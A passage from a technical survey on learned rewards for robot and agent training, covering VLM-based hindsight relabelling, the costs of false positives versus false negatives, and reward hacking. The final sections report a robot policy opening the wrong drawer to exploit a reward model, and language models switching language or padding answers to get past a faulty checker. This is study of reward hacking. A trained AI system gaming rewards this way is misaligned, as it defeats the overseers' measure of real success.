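2. **Propose an instruction.** The program picks one failed rollout from the group at random and gives the VLM its video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper touched nothing, the VLM should answer "Nothing", and the program discards the relabelling. Otherwise the VLM writes a short command for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
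3. **Score the whole group.** In separate queries, the same VLM judges whether each rollout completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
4. **Update the policy.** GRPO computes advantages from the new scores and adds the resulting objective to the one for the commanded task.

All the rollouts in a group share one new instruction because GRPO learns from the differences between their scores. Suppose two of eight rollouts score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9. An "unsure" score of 0.5 therefore makes a rollout's actions slightly more likely when most of the group failed. If the VLM proposes an instruction that no rollout carried out and then scores them all 0, the advantages are zero and the mistake has no effect.

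The fourth step also has to correct for the fact that the robot was following a different instruction. The full importance ratio, described earlier for policy gradients, multiplies the ratios of all the steps so far. In these rollouts the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, so a typical step would have counted for almost nothing. About 17% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, while the largest 10% carried 69% of the total weight. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step:

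$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t, g)}$$

Here $s_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $g$ is the commanded instruction, $g'$ is the new one, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the rollout. The median of this ratio was 0.94, which shrinks to 0.002 when multiplied over 100 steps. The single-step version corrects for how likely the action is in a given situation, but not for the different situations the robot would have reached if it had been following $g'$ from the start. It is therefore biased, but it worked, whereas two versions with the full product did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

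The VLM scored the new instructions, while the simulator scored the commanded task in the simulated experiments and a human operator scored it on the real robot. The results are therefore evidence that VLM labels can supplement a correct reward, but they don't show that a robot can learn from VLM labels alone.

The main test used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that changed the instructions but kept scenes from the policy's demonstrations. Learning from Hindsight took six training steps to reach the level where plain GRPO plateaued after about 30. On three of the four task suites, each step used 64 rollouts, so the method needed 384 rollouts instead of about 1,920. The new labels let training use 70 to 80% of the groups, compared with 20 to 40% for GRPO. The method also beat GRPO with progress rewards from Robometer, which score only the commanded task. It saves robot time but requires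 more computation, since the VLM took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors.

On a physical robot arm, the policy had learned nine tasks from demonstrations but always failed at a tenth, "put the green container in the bowl". After 160 rollouts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% with plain GRPO. Xu and colleagues trained each method only once on the real robot, so luck may account for part of the gap. At first, the robot often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. GRPO could only count these attempts as failures, while relabelling paired them with the word "tape", which helped the policy connect words to objects.

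### The sentence has to match the behaviour

Xu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the improvement by changing one part of the method at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rephrase-only: paraphrase the command and keep its rewards | Only slightly better than GRPO |
| Reward-only: keep the command and let the VLM score it | Only slightly better than GRPO |
| Random rewards for the relabelled groups | Little gain |
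| No "Nothing" answer | Smaller gain |
| No "unsure" answer | Smaller gain |
| No list of objects | Smaller gain |
| A VLM with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | Most of the gain remains |
| Instructions shuffled between groups (one task) | Success falls from 94% to 0% |

The reward-only result shows why another judge for the commanded task wasn't enough. If eight rollouts all fail, an accurate judge gives them all 0, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Random rewards create differences within the group, but they are unrelated to what the robot did.

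The shuffling test used the task "close the microwave", which the policy never completed at the start. Its failures received labels such as "put the mug inside the microwave" and "pull the microwave door open". Trained with these labels, it eventually succeeded 94% of the time. Xu and colleagues then gave each group another group's instruction but kept the rollouts, rewards and advantages the same, and success was 0%. Plain GRPO had also stayed at 0% on this task, so false pairings removed the whole benefit. The test can't show whether they also did harm, because success can't fall below 0%.

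Without the "Nothing" option, the VLM tends to invent an instruction even when the robot only hovered near an object, so idle movement becomes an example of success. Relabelling every group worked worse than relabelling only those below 0.8, since a group that already succeeds provides a reliable training signal for the commanded task and gains little from a second label.

Using failures as well as successes may also matter. Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier method that imitates relabelled rollouts with a contrastive loss. After 20 steps on one suite, the adapted version succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. The methods differ in more than one way, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

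### Failed attempts by software agents

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabelling to language models that operate websites and call online tools. Their rollouts are text, made up of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. The method works on stored failures and needs no further interaction with the websites:

1. A model classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious errors, such as invented observations, or with nothing useful in them.
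2. A model lists the facts and results that the agent actually obtained.
3. The relabeller, GPT-4o-mini, reads this list and writes a request that the attempt would satisfy, with a confidence score. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks the request against the full record. Both must give a confidence of at least 0.5, the threshold that worked best.
4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training examples.

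The relabeller gets up to three attempts. If none passes both judges, a fallback can keep the best attempt with a confidence of at least 0.4, even without the second judge's approval.

The training examples also include a comparison, which teaches the model that the attempt fits the new request better than the original one. The comparison preserves the information that the attempt missed its original goal, which plain imitation of relabelled rollouts loses. When Ding left the comparison out, success on new tasks fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

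To measure label quality, three people reviewed a sample from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. They found that 94.1% of 169 accepted labels were valid with the relabeller's judgment alone, compared with 97.1% of 137 with the second judge. The number of invalid labels fell from ten to four. If the 137 labels are a subset of the 169, the second judge rejected 26 valid labels to remove six invalid ones. That may be worthwhile when failures are plentiful, since processing 3,000 of them cost about three dollars.

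Both judges can still miss a bad label, as one of Ding's examples shows. On GitLab, a site for software projects, an agent had to list a user's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, eight of them recently updated, but overlooked the other three and reported that there were no old ones. The new request asks for all the open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the agent's search had returned this information. But the agent's final answer lists no issues, so a model trained on this pair learns to leave the request unanswered.

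The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, performed on 200 WebArena tasks that Ding kept out of the training data.

| Training data | Invalid labels | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | – | 17.8% |
| Plus failures with random requests | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Plus relabelled failures, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Plus relabelled failures, relabeller alone | 5.9% | 25.7% |
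| Plus relabelled failures, one model in both roles | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Plus relabelled failures, two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |

Across four models, relabelling improved on training with successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench, a benchmark of online tools. All four models are now old, so the scores show the effect of the training data, not what current agents can do. Most of the improvement came from relabelling, and the second judge added only 0.8 points for the 7B model. Pairing the failures with random requests also helped a little, unlike shuffling the instructions in the microwave task. It is unclear why this helped, since training on the same failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%.

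### How many wrong labels are too many?

Ding derives a simple bound on the damage from wrong labels. Let $p$ be the share of accepted labels that are valid, $\Delta$ the gain that perfect labels would bring, and $\varepsilon$ a limit on the harm from invalid ones, measured on the same scale. The expected gain is then at least

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

The guaranteed gain is $p\Delta - (1-p)\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels that are valid, $\Delta$ is the benefit of a valid label and $\varepsilon$ is the harm from an invalid one. It is positive as long as $\varepsilon < \frac{p}{1-p}\Delta$. That limit is about $16\Delta$ when 94.1% of labels are valid and about $33\Delta$ when 97.1% are. If an invalid label does ten times as much harm as a valid one does good, the guaranteed gain is $0.94\Delta - 0.59\Delta = 0.35\Delta$ with 94.1% valid labels and $0.97\Delta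 - 0.29\Delta = 0.68\Delta$ with 97.1%.

The table allows a rough estimate of the harm from invalid labels. The gain over training with successes only was 7.9 points when 94.1% of labels were valid and 8.7 points when 97.1% were. If the bound held as an equation, these results would give a $\Delta$ of about 9.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 17, so an invalid label would do almost twice as much harm as a valid one does good. With these values, the expected gain when 85% of labels are valid is 5.5 points, close to the 4.5 that Ding measured. The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because it rests on a difference of 0.8 points between two results and the number of accepted labels also varied.

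The bound assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that the harm from each one is limited. Ding therefore calls it a plausibility argument rather than a guarantee. With 2,144 accepted labels, an error rate of 2.9% means about 62 invalid ones. If these are spread over unrelated requests, valid examples of similar tasks probably outweigh each one. If all 62 come from the mistake in the GitLab example, they consistently teach the model to search for a list and then not report it. The value of $p$ is the same in both cases, so a high average precision can't rule out the second.

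### When the relabeller is wrong

Instead of rejecting doubtful labels, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) give them less weight in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*. Their agent follows directions through simulated buildings. When it takes a wrong turn, a VLM writes directions for the route it actually took, and the agent learns to imitate that route. Each example is weighted by a CLIP similarity score. Half of the score compares the whole route with the whole text, and the other half compares individual frames with the landmarks that the text mentions.

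With these weights, the agent reached its destination in 62.6% of attempts, compared with 59.1% when every label had a weight of 0.1 and 58.6% when every label had a weight of 1.0. But the average similarity score was about 0.3, and Kim and colleagues report no test of a fixed weight near that value. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better average weight rather than from distinguishing good labels from bad ones. The landmark half of the score also ignores directions, so writing "left" where the agent went right does not change it.

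The methods differ in what happens to a wrong label that reaches training.

| Method | Safeguard | Effect of a wrong label that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues | Relabelling waits until the generator passes an accuracy test | No reward, if the environment scores the new instruction |
| Colas and colleagues | None beyond the reward classifier | A false reward, because the same classifier chooses and scores the goal |
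| Xu and colleagues | The VLM can abstain, then scores the whole group in separate queries | No effect if all scores are equal, otherwise a false lesson with limited influence |
| Ding | A second model checks the label | The agent imitates the attempt as a success |
| Kim and colleagues | Similarity between video and text sets the weight | The agent imitates the route, with less weight if the mismatch is visible to CLIP |

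Relabelling seems to work better when the judge is independent of the relabeller. In Ding's test, using a different model as the second judge left fewer invalid labels than using one model in both roles (2.9% against 4.4%), though the samples were small. Xu and colleagues use the same VLM to write the instruction and to score it. If it misidentifies the tape as the green container when writing the instruction, it may well do so again when scoring. Their correct reward for the commanded task limits the effect of such mistakes, because a policy that brings the tape still gets no reward for "put the green container in the bowl". A robot without a simulator or a human operator to supply that reward would lack this protection, and none of these studies tests how relabelling works in that case.

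## Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A success detector usually outputs a probability, and its designer chooses how high that probability must be before the agent earns a reward. A higher threshold causes fewer false positives but more false negatives, so the designer has to decide which error does more damage.

Lin and colleagues argue that false positives are usually worse than false negatives. A false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that doesn't achieve the goal. After a false negative, the agent can still learn as long as other successful states earn a reward. For example, a robot meant to fold shirts will learn to heap them if it is rewarded for heaps. If it gets no reward for shirts folded in shadow, it can still learn from those folded in good light, though it may learn more slowly and end up with a slightly worse policy.

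One experiment compared false positives and false negatives by training a simulated arm to move its gripper to a point, using an off-policy algorithm with hindsight relabelling. Some runs turned negative rewards into positive ones with a fixed probability, and others turned positive rewards into negative ones. The agent learned the task even with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

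Equal false-positive and false-negative rates can still produce different numbers of errors. If 20 of 1,000 transitions reach the goal, a false-positive rate of 10% corrupts 98 rewards and a false-negative rate of 10% corrupts two. The numbers match only when half the transitions reach the goal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give a similar warning about their experiments on language models that write code, in which they varied the two rates separately.

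Random flips also don't create a particular wrong state for the agent to return to. Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. If errors are random, the average learned reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r$$

With 30% false positives and no false negatives, the average reward is 0.3 for a failure and 1 for a success. If the rates are swapped, the averages are 0 and 0.7. The gap is 0.7 in both cases, so reaching the goal is still the best choice. But false positives add noise to many more transitions, which probably explains much of the damage in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

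This gap, $J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$, also matters for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model of GRPO that training improves the policy if $J$ is positive and makes it worse if $J$ is negative. The two kinds of error count equally in $J$, but false positives still seem slightly more harmful in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, cites coding experiments by Rad and colleagues. With $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

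### Rewarding only exact matches

Lin and colleagues took their argument to its limit with a reward that has no false positives. The agent earns $R_+ = 1$ if its next observation $o_{t+1}$ is identical to the goal observation $o_g$, and $R_- = -1$ otherwise. Ruling out false positives this way assumes that an observation determines the state. If the gripper hides a cup in both images, the images can match even though the cup is in different places.

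Two camera images are practically never identical, so without relabelling every reward would be −1. Relabelling makes the reward learnable because the program can copy the next observation into the goal, which guarantees a match. For each transition drawn from the replay buffer, the program chooses a goal as follows:

| Goal | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation | 0.45 | 1 |
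| A later observation from the same episode | 0.45 | Almost always −1 |
| The original goal | 0.10 | Almost always −1 |

Lin and colleagues call this reward balancing because about 45% of the rewards are positive. The agent learns from the later observations how to reach goals that are several steps away, and the original goals keep the training data close to what users will ask for.

Many of the negative rewards are wrong. A rope that lies a millimetre from its position in the goal image is close enough for any practical purpose but still gets a reward of −1. The second refinement, reward filtering, uses the Q-function to find such cases. Lin and colleagues use 50-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.98, so an agent that reaches the goal and stays there has a return of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. If the next observation doesn't achieve the goal, the return is at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48. The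 program therefore discards a transition with a negative reward if the Q-function gives it a value above 49, halfway between the two. If the Q-function's values were too high early in training, the program would discard correct rewards, so Lin and colleagues start them low.

A policy trained this way aims for one exact observation and may pass through perfectly good states on the way. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting delay. Let $t_1$ be the smallest number of steps in which the agent can reach any state that achieves the goal, and $d$ the largest number of steps it needs to get from one such state to another. After reaching the nearest successful state, the agent could get to the exact goal in at most $d$ more steps. A fully trained policy therefore takes at most

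$$\frac{t_1 + d}{t_1}$$

times as long as necessary. With $t_1 = 20$ and $d = 4$, the ratio is 24/20 = 1.2. The limit is less reassuring for goals that many different states satisfy. If a robot can fold a shirt in 200 steps but needs 300 to turn one acceptable result into another, the ratio is 2.5. The bound also applies only to the final policy, not to how long training takes.

The hardest test was a simulated rope of 15 links, which a robot had to push into the shape shown in a goal image with three pushes. Lin and colleagues compared exact matching with three learned rewards, based on an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a network pretrained for planning. Only exact matching and the true reward produced reasonably accurate policies. The agents with learned rewards found states that scored highly without achieving the goal. Each method had only two runs, too few to measure small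 differences reliably, but the agents with learned rewards failed at the task altogether.

The same experiments also show that false negatives can be harmful. Without filtering, the agent did not learn to push the rope. When a physical arm had to reach a point, exact matching with both refinements performed about as well as the true reward. Without the refinements, it performed much worse and training eventually diverged. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the many negative rewards, a large share of which were false.

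### When successes are rare

Exact matching isn't possible when the goal is a sentence, so a detector has to judge which rollouts succeeded. How far its positive answers can be trusted depends on how often the policy succeeds. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that succeed and $s$ the detector's sensitivity, the share of successes it recognises. The share of reported successes that are real, called precision, is

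$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + \rho_+(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 rollouts and a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Rollouts that succeed | Successes found | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 5 | 8% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 95% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 50 | 900 | 99% |

The row for 0.5% matches the earlier example of relabelling, where one rollout in ten achieved one of 20 candidate goals. At a 2% success rate, halving the false negatives would raise precision only from 27% to 28%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 42%. As the policy improves, false negatives become the more common error, so a threshold that suits the start of training may be too strict later.

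Low precision doesn't necessarily stop learning. Suppose a policy that succeeds 2% of the time learns to imitate every rollout the detector accepts and reproduces that mixture exactly. Its success rate rises to 27% after one round and 87% after two, because successes are 18 times as likely to pass as failures. This only works if the errors are random. If all 490 false positives came from one trick that the detector always accepts, the success rate would still reach 27% after one round but fall to 25% after the second.

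Current judges seem to make more false positives when success is hard to see. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of their errors were false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots can't show that the agent finished every part of a long task. The 88% figure depends partly on how many attempts failed, but the increase in the false-positive rate doesn't.

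### Noisy rewards from vision-language models

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a VLM helps an agent that rarely receives any reward from its environment. A written walkthrough divided each game into a series of instructions. The agent earned an extra reward when the VLM's encoding of the agent's behaviour was similar to its encoding of the current instruction.

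The VLM gave high scores to many attempts that didn't match the instruction. It did so when Huang and colleagues played the video backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had to fetch a key earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

To reduce such rewards, they designed a stricter reward function called BiMI. It gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set with examples of correct behaviour. The reward is smaller for instructions that the VLM often judges complete. If $p(l)$ is the share of recent time steps at which instruction $l$ passed the threshold, the reward is $1 - p(l)$, so an instruction that passed 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.7.

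The table shows scores for one of the two VLM rewards, which evaluates only the current frame. Higher scores are better, but they aren't comparable across games.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration and VLM | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
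| Exploration and VLM with BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The agent earns the exploration reward for seeing new things, regardless of the instructions. The original VLM reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. BiMI made it much more useful in Minigrid, but combining BiMI with exploration clearly beat exploration alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, every version of the VLM reward made the agent perform worse. The VLMs were fine-tuned versions of CLIP and a similar video model, so the scores are weak evidence about current VLMs.

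Huang and colleagues also compared the two errors directly, using a reward based on the game's true state. One version removed some of the rewards for completing instructions (false negatives). The other kept them all and added one-off rewards, a tenth of the normal size, at other places on the map (false positives). The false positives lowered the final score more. But the comparison matched the percentage of rewards removed to the percentage of the map that gave a false reward. The map has many more places than the walkthrough has steps, so the agent with false positives probably faced many more errors.

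Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument treats the extra reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. Overestimates raise an upper bound on the policy's shortfall, while underestimates leave it unchanged, but a higher bound doesn't prove that the policy gets worse. They acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the effect of false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. Bahdanau and colleagues similarly suggest that early false positives gave their agent easier targets.

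### Treating unknown outcomes as failures

If false negatives do little harm, a program could assume that every rollout of unknown outcome failed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried this in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using fixed datasets in which only a few transitions had reward labels. They gave the unlabeled transitions a reward of zero, the lowest possible.

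Giving unlabelled transitions zero reward is harmless if the labelled transitions are a random sample. If 1% of transitions have labels, the false-negative rate is effectively 99%, but successes still rank above failures because a success has an average reward of 0.01 and a failure has 0.

For other datasets, Yu and colleagues calculate how much performance the wrong rewards can cost:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\beta(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big)$$

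Here $d_\beta$ is the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and $d_\pi$ is its share under the learned policy. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the data. If it is a failure that receives a false reward of 1, the policy may learn to choose it all the time, which contributes (0.01 − 1)(0 − 1) = 0.99 to the sum. If it is a success that receives 0, the worst the policy can do is abandon it, which contributes only (0.01 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0.01. The loss from a false negative is therefore limited by how common the action was in the data, while the loss from a false positive can be much larger. Many false negatives can still add up to a large loss.

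The table shows success rates on four simulated tasks that involve opening and closing doors and drawers. "Selection" means the program used only the unlabelled transitions with the highest estimated values.

| Rewards for the unlabelled data | Average of four tasks | Closing a door |
|---|---|---|
| Data not used | 33.4% | 4.0% |
| Learned reward | 41.0% | 99.3% |
| Zero | 56.4% | 12.3% |
| Zero, with selection | 71.2% | 54.0% |
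| True reward | 59.4% | 48.3% |
| True reward, with selection | 70.1% | 65.3% |

On average, zero rewards worked nearly as well as the true ones, even though about 60% of the unlabelled data in one analysis showed successes at the task. Closing a door was an exception, where the learned reward did far better than zero rewards. False negatives can't fully explain that gap, since even the true reward led to only 48% success. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot learned from a few mediocre labelled attempts and a million random unlabelled transitions. Zero rewards lowered its score from 28.7 to 9.9, and selection raised it to 33.2.

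Part of the method's success comes from the learning algorithm, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Good unlabelled attempts can therefore improve the policy even if their rewards are zero. The learned rewards used for comparison also performed poorly. They came from models trained on small sets of labels, and in a maze task they led to no successes. Yu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that using zero rewards would work better than using a good modern reward model.

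A less extreme option is to accept only confident judgments. In *VLAW* (2026), Guo, Lee and colleagues improve a robot policy with rollouts that a video model generates, 500 per task in each round. A fine-tuned VLM judges these rollouts, and the policy learns to imitate those it accepts. On 40 rollouts that people had labelled by hand, asking the VLM for a plain yes or no gave these results:

| | VLM answers yes | VLM answers no |
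|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The VLM accepted 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of the rollouts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accept a rollout only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced false positives. Rejecting a good rollout does little harm here because the video model can generate another. Similarly, in relabelling, a rollout that loses one correct label may still provide others.

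Over two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five real-robot tasks rose from 46% to 87%. A policy that imitated only successful real rollouts reached 75%, which shows that the generated rollouts helped. No experiment compared policies trained with and without the threshold, so its contribution is unknown.

### When missed successes do more harm

Lin and colleagues' argument depends on the agent finding other successes that earn a reward. If an untrained policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect detector gives it a 63% chance of at least one rewarded success in 1,000 attempts. A detector that misses 90% of successes lowers that chance to 9.5%. If no success is rewarded, a sparse reward stays at zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a policy that never produces a success never starts to learn, even if the reward is correct. Hindsight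 relabelling avoids this problem only when goals are observations, because then no detector has to confirm the labels.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, successes that the detector consistently misses, using language models that solve arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the program that checked answers rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers were false negatives at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while another added repetitive English words that confused the language check. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with correct rewards. The false negatives mostly delayed learning, but they also changed how the models answered, which would be a problem for a user who wanted English.

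The models could recover because they were able to change the property that caused the rejections. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a program rejects every answer in one subject, the model gets no useful signal there, since it can't change the subject of the question. Similarly, a robot can move a shirt out of the shadow before folding it, but it can't change the shirt's colour. A detector that misses every folded dark shirt gives the robot no useful signal on dark shirts. If one shirt in ten is dark, that detector can still have 90% sensitivity, the same as the detector in the table of success rates. The designer therefore can't tell from an average error rate whether a detector's false negatives are harmless, and has to measure them separately for each kind of object and each way of succeeding.

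False negatives can also become more common as the policy improves, as in adversarial reward learning methods such as AGILE.

False positives don't always make the policy worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tasks whose weak tests accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, these naturally occurring false positives inflated the reward during training but didn't affect accuracy on held-out data. They conclude that an error's rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

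## Can a policy exploit the learned reward while its success rate rises?

Reward hacking means raising the training reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended goal. It is usually noticeable because the reward rises while true success stays flat or falls, as when Tien and colleagues' feeding robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. People who train robots therefore check that the reward model scores successes above failures before training, and that the success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where both checks pass while the policy learns to open the wrong drawer.

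### The wrong drawer

The instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer of the simulated cabinet starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot accomplishes little. The simulator's record of the drawer positions determines each outcome, so the reward model does not affect the measurement.

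The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for another 5,040 attempts per run, with one reward at the end of each attempt. In the main experiment, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer assigned to the last frame. In the control experiment, it was the true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm.

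| Reward used in training | Runs | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change with true completion is within the margin of error. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in every Robometer run, including three repeat runs. Over all eight runs per reward, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion, and the success rate was 4.5 points lower. The runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused these differences.

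The published reward is the one Liang and colleagues used for training on a physical arm. It penalizes the policy at every step, adds Robometer's progress score, and stops the penalty once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability exceeded that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer avoided some of the penalty. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, the policy learned to avoid moving the wrong object, so the problem depends on the task.

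Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, which had already had some training on both learned rewards. Its success rate rose by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failure rate by 3.8. In the same test scenes, compared before and after training, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Both rates could rise together because most of the new wrong-object failures replaced other failures in which the policy had achieved little.

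The policies trained in simulation then ran on a physical arm without further training. The physical cabinet was built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rise in success under Robometer, 21 successes against 13, could be due to chance.

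### How the accuracy figure hides the problem

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Let $S$, $W$ and $N$ stand for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and let $\lambda$ be the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Then

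$$A_{S,\text{all failures}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so $\lambda = 0.17$. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against these and 0.914 against the other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Robometer came closer to this worst case with the second starting policy. Across the attempts before, during and after training, its AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, which is below chance, while its overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

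Luo and colleagues then rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.602. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. Both models detect that a drawer is opening but do not distinguish which drawer the instruction names. This is compatible with the tests by Liang and colleagues, in which Robometer matched videos to instructions better than its competitors did. Those videos showed different tasks, whereas these show the same action and differ only in the drawer opened.

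The result is a bad sign for hindsight relabelling, which should be able to use a rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer as an example of "open the top drawer". A reward function that gives a higher score for opening the middle drawer under that instruction would teach the policy the wrong meaning of "top". Luo and colleagues did not train with relabelling, so how much damage this would do is unknown.

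### Which outcomes become more common

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes grew. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of rollout $\tau$ under the initial policy and $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the trained one. Training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over rollouts of the trained policy $\pi$. It is zero if $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ produce the same rollouts equally often, and it grows as they diverge. A large $\beta$ heavily penalises divergence from $\pi_0$, so optimisation is weak.

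To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The policy affects only the second term, whose maximum is zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of each initial rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a group of rollouts $c$, such as the wrong-object failures, the share changes from $p_0(c)$ to

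$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

with both averages taken over the initial policy's rollouts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the group's mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean over all rollouts. A group grows if its mean is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures don't have to outscore successes. They only have to outscore the average attempt, and most attempts achieve little.

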